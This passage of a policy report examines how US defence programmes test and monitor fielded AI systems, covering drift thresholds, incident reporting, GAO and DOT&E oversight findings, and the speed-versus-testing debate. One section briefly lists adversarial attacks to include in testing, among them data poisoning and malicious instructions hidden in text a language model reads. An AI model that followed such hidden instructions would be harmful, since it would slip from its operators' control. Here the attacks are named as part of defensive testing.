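The Pentagon's operational-test manual requires programme managers to have processes to "detect, track, and respond to deviations in performance" after fielding. Courtney proposes automated monitoring for drift, quarterly test reviews for the department's priority AI projects and yearly updates to the assurance case of every fielded AI system. Scheduled reviews are useful for slow changes, but a unit can move to a new theatre the day after a review, so a programme also needs limits that trigger action at once. The limits below are invented and assume that one cue in ten is normally wrong.

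| What the unit monitors | Restrict use | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Cues checked against another source | 6 or more of 25 are wrong | More than 17 of 100 are wrong |
| Operators' response to wrong cues that testers have planted | They accept more than 30 per cent | They accept more than 50 per cent |
| Enemy decoys | Intelligence staff report a new type | A decoy fools both the detector and an operator |
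| Model version | No restriction is enough | It differs from the approved version |

A restriction might require the operator to have a second source before ordering fire. This is often better than switching off the drone, which would leave the helicopter crew without the drone's warnings.

The two limits on wrong cues serve different purposes. Suppose the drone sends 20 cues a day and analysts have time to check five. Checking a batch of 100 takes 20 days, and if the error rate has doubled, operators will have received about 80 wrong cues by then instead of 40. Checking a batch of 25 takes five days. This batch has a 97 per cent chance of triggering a restriction if the error rate has risen to 40 per cent, but only a 38 per cent chance if it has doubled to 20 per cent. If the error rate has not changed, the smaller batch would cause two or three unnecessary restrictions a year.

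Analysts should choose which cues to check at random, because the easiest ones to check may also be the easiest for the detector. Checking cues cannot reveal launchers the drone missed, since those produce no cue. To estimate misses, the unit could occasionally park a stand-in launcher along the drone's route.

The workshop report describes a Lockheed Martin design that monitors both the model's performance and the environmental conditions it depends on. When the system raises an alert, switches to a fallback or disables the model, it records the reason so that people can trace the decision later. Operators can adjust the thresholds for each mission, which is useful, but a commander who needs the drone could relax a threshold to keep it flying. The programme should therefore treat a relaxed threshold as a change in risk that needs its own approval.

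In Mutuel's plan for the Army, reports from the commands that monitor fielded equipment would feed a closed-loop risk management system. If a desert unit reported that the drone kept labelling buses as launchers, for example, the safety team would recalculate the risk, the responsible officials would restrict the drone or accept the new risk, and the developers would work on a correction. The corrected version would go through the same tracing and tests as any other change. The plan gives no deadlines or trigger values, such as the number of mislabelled buses that would require action.

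### Testing outside the programme's schedule

A manager who needs to pass a review may not welcome a test that could reveal a new problem. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, suggest testing new technology separately from the programme that might use it. A small team tests a component, finds its faults and redesigns it without delaying any programme's milestones. Programme managers can then use the results to decide whether to adopt the component. "Trust" here means a manager's confidence in a technology, rather than an operator's reliance on it.

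Agte and Santos's team at the Navy tried the strategy on a unit that ends a missile's flight if the missile strays off course. Traditionally, a person on the ground sends that command by radio. The new unit decides automatically by comparing its GPS position with boundaries that engineers loaded before the flight. In September 2025, the team installed it on a crewed NASA aircraft and had the pilots cross virtual boundaries. The unit issued the correct termination commands after the crossings and when the team simulated a loss of GPS. It also disabled itself correctly after passing a preset gate. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

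This is encouraging evidence about cost, but not about learned components, because the unit follows written rules that engineers can review and test.

The strategy could still be useful after retraining, with the programme flying the new detector over a desert range on a crewed aircraft before deciding whether to replace the old version. Because these flights are cheaper, testers could run more of the trials that a learned function needs. The results would apply to the drone only if the height, camera angle and vibration were similar. Agte and colleagues reproduced the missile's data connections on the NASA aircraft but acknowledge that the unit was mounted differently.

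### Adding attacks to the test programme

Courtney, a Navy lieutenant writing in the proceedings of a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, points out that cybersecurity requirements for AI and the operational-test process are separate. A system could pass its performance tests, even with unfamiliar inputs, and still fail against an enemy who looks for its weak points. Courtney recommends that every AI programme include deliberate attacks during model evaluation, before testers move on to the integrated system and then to operational conditions. The attacks would include poisoned data, misleading inputs, attempts to copy the model, and malicious instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. Testers would also check the origin of any ready-made components.

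Live-fire testers already have to try data poisoning and deception, but Courtney's test would reveal weaknesses earlier, while the developers could still change the model cheaply. The test should be repeated after retraining, because new weights may have new weaknesses, and after any report that the enemy has changed tactics. The proposal sets no pass mark and includes no cost estimate.

The results would go into an "AI bill of materials", a file that stays with the model when one service passes it to another. It would also list the training data, software, licences and any models from other suppliers, so a programme could check whether a supplier's change affects its own system.

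Courtney also proposes three levels of approval. Low-risk office software would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools such as predictive maintenance would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Safety-critical systems such as autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case. The levels would save time, but sorting systems by type could put some at the wrong level. A maintenance tool that misses a cracked rotor part can cause the loss of a helicopter, so it would be better to sort systems by the severity of the possible mishap.

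### The proposed incident reporting programme

A unit that discovers a fault may not know who else uses the same model. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in draft text from May 2026, would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. An incident would include any event in which an AI system:

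- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- seriously degrades performance in real or realistic conditions
- could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last item covers near misses. If an operator noticed just in time that a supposed launcher was a bus, the event could count even though nobody fired. A vulnerability would be a weakness that could have such effects, for example a roof pattern that hides launchers from the detector.

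A designated official would decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the two higher levels, the official could coordinate repairs, new tests or limits on use. Department-wide cases would also need a written plan and confirmation that any mitigations were in place before operational use continued. The programme would include a way to get logs and model information when a supplier holds them.

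*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says that no federal programme currently monitors AI incidents and vulnerabilities comprehensively. It calls the draft's definitions "incredibly broad". For the drone, they leave unclear whether units should report every wrong cue or only those beyond the error rate that an official has accepted. Too many routine reports could make the serious ones easy to miss. The draft would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", which the firm thinks may be less protection than contractors hope for. A contractor might still worry about losing work over the fault it disclosed.

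The proposal had not become law by 8 December 2026. The House passed its version of the annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but a Senate vote to move towards debating its own version failed. A new text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill. Congress can drop or rewrite a provision before enactment, so programmes should check the final act before writing the May definitions into their contracts. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes a separate October proposal that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

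## Do defence programmes do this in practice?

Hazard logs, operator trials and monitoring in service all need staff, and outsiders can learn more about the staff than about their analyses. The best public evidence on current projects is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, the congressional auditor. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for this approach, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. The tenets are much looser than MIL-STD-882E, and none is a method of hazard analysis. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memorandum is not a department instruction, though the department has signalled that programmes should follow it (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report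 shows*, 2026).

### What ten projects reported

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The answers in the table come from NPR and from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

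| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some and four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it and three did not know |
| Project requirements | Four respondents said that none matched the tenets |
| Oversight bodies | Nine components had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven components had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

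The four offices that had identified no risks may be a bigger concern than the six that had identified some. A tool for targeting or surveillance almost certainly has hazards, and MIL-STD-882E requires a programme to look for them near the start. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the result.

GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent. The officials were also describing their own projects. They answered between June and August 2025, so the survey does not cover any effects of the 2026 directives.

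Two of the reported obstacles would directly affect a hazard analyst. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in classified settings. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models.

### Who was there to help

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had a Responsible AI Division to support such projects. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist. As of February 2026 only three were filled, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

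A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Air Force officials building their own oversight system had trouble finding out about other components' practices. The council has since met again but still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

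GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October. The department did not answer NPR's question about when it would do so.

Each programme and its contractor are responsible for analysing hazards, so that work can still happen while the posts are empty. However, a programme whose safety engineers have never assessed a neural network has fewer specialists to ask. The department may also struggle to count the specialists it has elsewhere. GAO had earlier recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

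### What the new directives changed

Between May 2025 and November 2026, a series of decisions changed who oversees this work and how long they have to do it.

| Date | Decision | Effect on testers and safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reorganisation of the operational test office | Fewer staff and no contractor support |
| August 2025 | Move of the CDAO | It reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary |
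| November 2025 | Acquisition reform | Less test oversight and streamlined test requirements |
| January 2026 | AI strategy | New commercial models within 30 days of release, and a board that can waive requirements |
| June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Standard test methods to be developed, with no office named to lead assurance |
| November 2026 | Renaming of the CDAO | It becomes the Super Intelligence Office |

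Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Barrier Removal Board, created in January, can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring. The board therefore cannot waive the initial operational test that the law requires for a major weapon. MIL-STD-882E and the operational-test manual are not statutes, so the board might be able to waive parts of them. Kane and Chaudhry give no example of the board waiving a hazard analysis.

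The June memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars but provides no funding for it. Congress had already authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had established none of them by August 2026, although all three deadlines had passed.

The November renaming seems to have changed little by itself, since existing programmes continue. The office's description of its job, published in Soldier Systems, is to put "SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale", and it does not mention testing or assurance. GAO addressed its October recommendations to the office under its old name, so the renamed office inherits the vacancies and the missing charter.

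### The cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) leads the Pentagon office that oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office reviews the tests that show whether mitigations work with real users, though it does not write hazard analyses. A programme that has left out a difficult condition may first learn of the omission from this review.

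The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It cited an internal review that had found redundant functions that were not required by law and slowed weapons delivery. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office previously had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Other counts differ. The May 2025 posts in a GAO table add up to 89, while an August letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes 126 authorised civilian positions from the same GAO review.

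The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell by about a third, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. By the official's count, the number of programmes per person still rose, from 2.8 to 3.8. The list shrank for reasons besides staffing. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some programmes had been cancelled or merged, and that the office decided others no longer needed oversight.

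GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and, for some programmes, without the necessary expertise. According to the letter, staff also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. Missing expertise is especially risky for a programme with a learned component, because a reviewer trained on conventional weapons may not ask whether 3,000 test images came from only 30 approaches.

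Fast-track programmes get less of this oversight. The "middle tier" route lets a programme skip some of the usual acquisition steps to deliver sooner. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. The letter quotes GAO's concern that the services may be using such routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

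DOT&E gives a more positive account in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which states that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations.

### Compared with 2023

The National Academies examined the Air Force's testing of AI in 2023 and found that the service was in the early stages of adopting modern AI. They recommended that it appoint a senior leader to champion AI testing and that it test AI systems throughout their lives, instead of mainly before fielding.

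Written guidance has improved since then, with the operational-test manual of 2024 and the developmental guidebook of 2025. AI has also moved much further into operations. But department-wide leadership is unsettled, since the June memorandum does not specify who is responsible for assurance. Testing throughout a system's life also looks uncertain, given that the teams on three of ten projects could not say whether anyone would monitor their outputs. The National Academies studied one service and GAO surveyed ten components, so their findings do not measure a trend. Together they suggest that a tester in 2026 has better instructions than in 2023 but fewer people in the central offices to help apply them.

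### The dispute over speed

Those who want faster fielding argue that delay also kills troops, by leaving them without equipment that would protect them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the national security risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, who blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. Early use can also produce evidence that a test range cannot, because real enemies improvise and units find uses that nobody planned.

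Critics reply that a hazard remains when a review is cancelled, and that operators or civilians will then discover it. Civilians had no say in the decision, and operators may not have had any either. The Brennan Center adds that reliance on AI can reduce people to points on a screen and make soldiers less sensitive to killing.

A simple comparison shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a system would prevent b deaths a month and an assessment would delay it by d months. Let q be the probability that the assessment would find and correct a serious flaw, and h the number of deaths the flaw would otherwise cause before somebody noticed it in service. Waiting saves lives on balance if

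q × h > b × d.

If, to use invented values, a system would prevent one death a month and a six-month assessment has a 10 per cent chance of finding such a flaw, waiting is better only if the flaw would kill more than 60 people. If the chance is 60 per cent, the threshold falls to ten. Advocates of speed tend to assume that the system would prevent many deaths a month (a high b) and that the chance of finding a flaw is small (a low q), but both are hard to know without testing. The formula also counts all deaths equally, though the soldiers a system protects and the civilians it endangers are different people.

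Monitoring matters to both sides because it reduces h. A unit that notices within a week that its drone mistakes buses for launchers will do less harm than one that takes a year to notice. The case for learning from early fielding therefore depends on someone recording the errors.

The main public example, Maven, is discouraging. This Pentagon system, which finds objects in images and video, identified 60 per cent of objects correctly in 2024 evaluations by an Army corps, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures may be a poor guide to the current system, but Kane and Chaudhry found no later public ones. They report that US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, and that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct.

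The number of reviewers also limits how quickly a unit can use such a system safely. If a careful check took ten minutes (an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets a day would take 167 hours, or about seven analysts on duty around the clock. Project Maven reports that the system has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, which would require about 35 analysts at all times. A headquarters that increased its targets without adding analysts would have to shorten the check.

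Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of many old requirements. (Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.) Approval to connect software to military networks can now take 12 to 18 months, and they propose a faster provisional approval. That approval concerns cybersecurity, and they want to keep a separate, independent check of whether the model does what its supplier claims. Because the approval and the check are separate, a programme can save a year of paperwork without shortening the trials that support its hazard log.

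Testing is not the only cause of delay, either. GAO's July 2026 assessment of weapon programmes found that many were still late and identified mature technologies as a way to deliver faster. Its December 2025 review of test policy recommended involving testers early. According to the August letter, the department had acted on none of that review's 13 recommendations.

### What outsiders cannot check

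Few completed hazard analyses of fielded machine-learning systems are public. Hazard logs describe a weapon's weaknesses, which is a good reason to classify them, and contractors may consider the details of their models proprietary. GAO notes that the Department of Defense is also exempt from the requirement that other federal agencies list their uses of AI. An outsider may therefore not know that a system exists or whether anyone has analysed its hazards.

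Some public test results have become harder to find. On 30 July 2026 the operational test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has put copies online. The reports showed which weapons had done badly in tests, though they were not hazard analyses. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes objections from members of Congress, who say the law requires an unclassified version.

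The evidence that the methods work therefore comes largely from case studies by the people who devised them. Some of these studies are about fictional systems, such as the Navy's package robots. Even the strongest comparison, the FAA's trial of STPA, used civil aviation systems rather than weapons.

Classified programmes may have done excellent work that outsiders cannot see. Without revealing details of a weapon, they could release some evidence, such as how many hazards each method found before fielding and how many more appeared in service. The Pentagon's inspector general may also provide evidence through a follow-up evaluation of earlier AI recommendations, announced in the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026).
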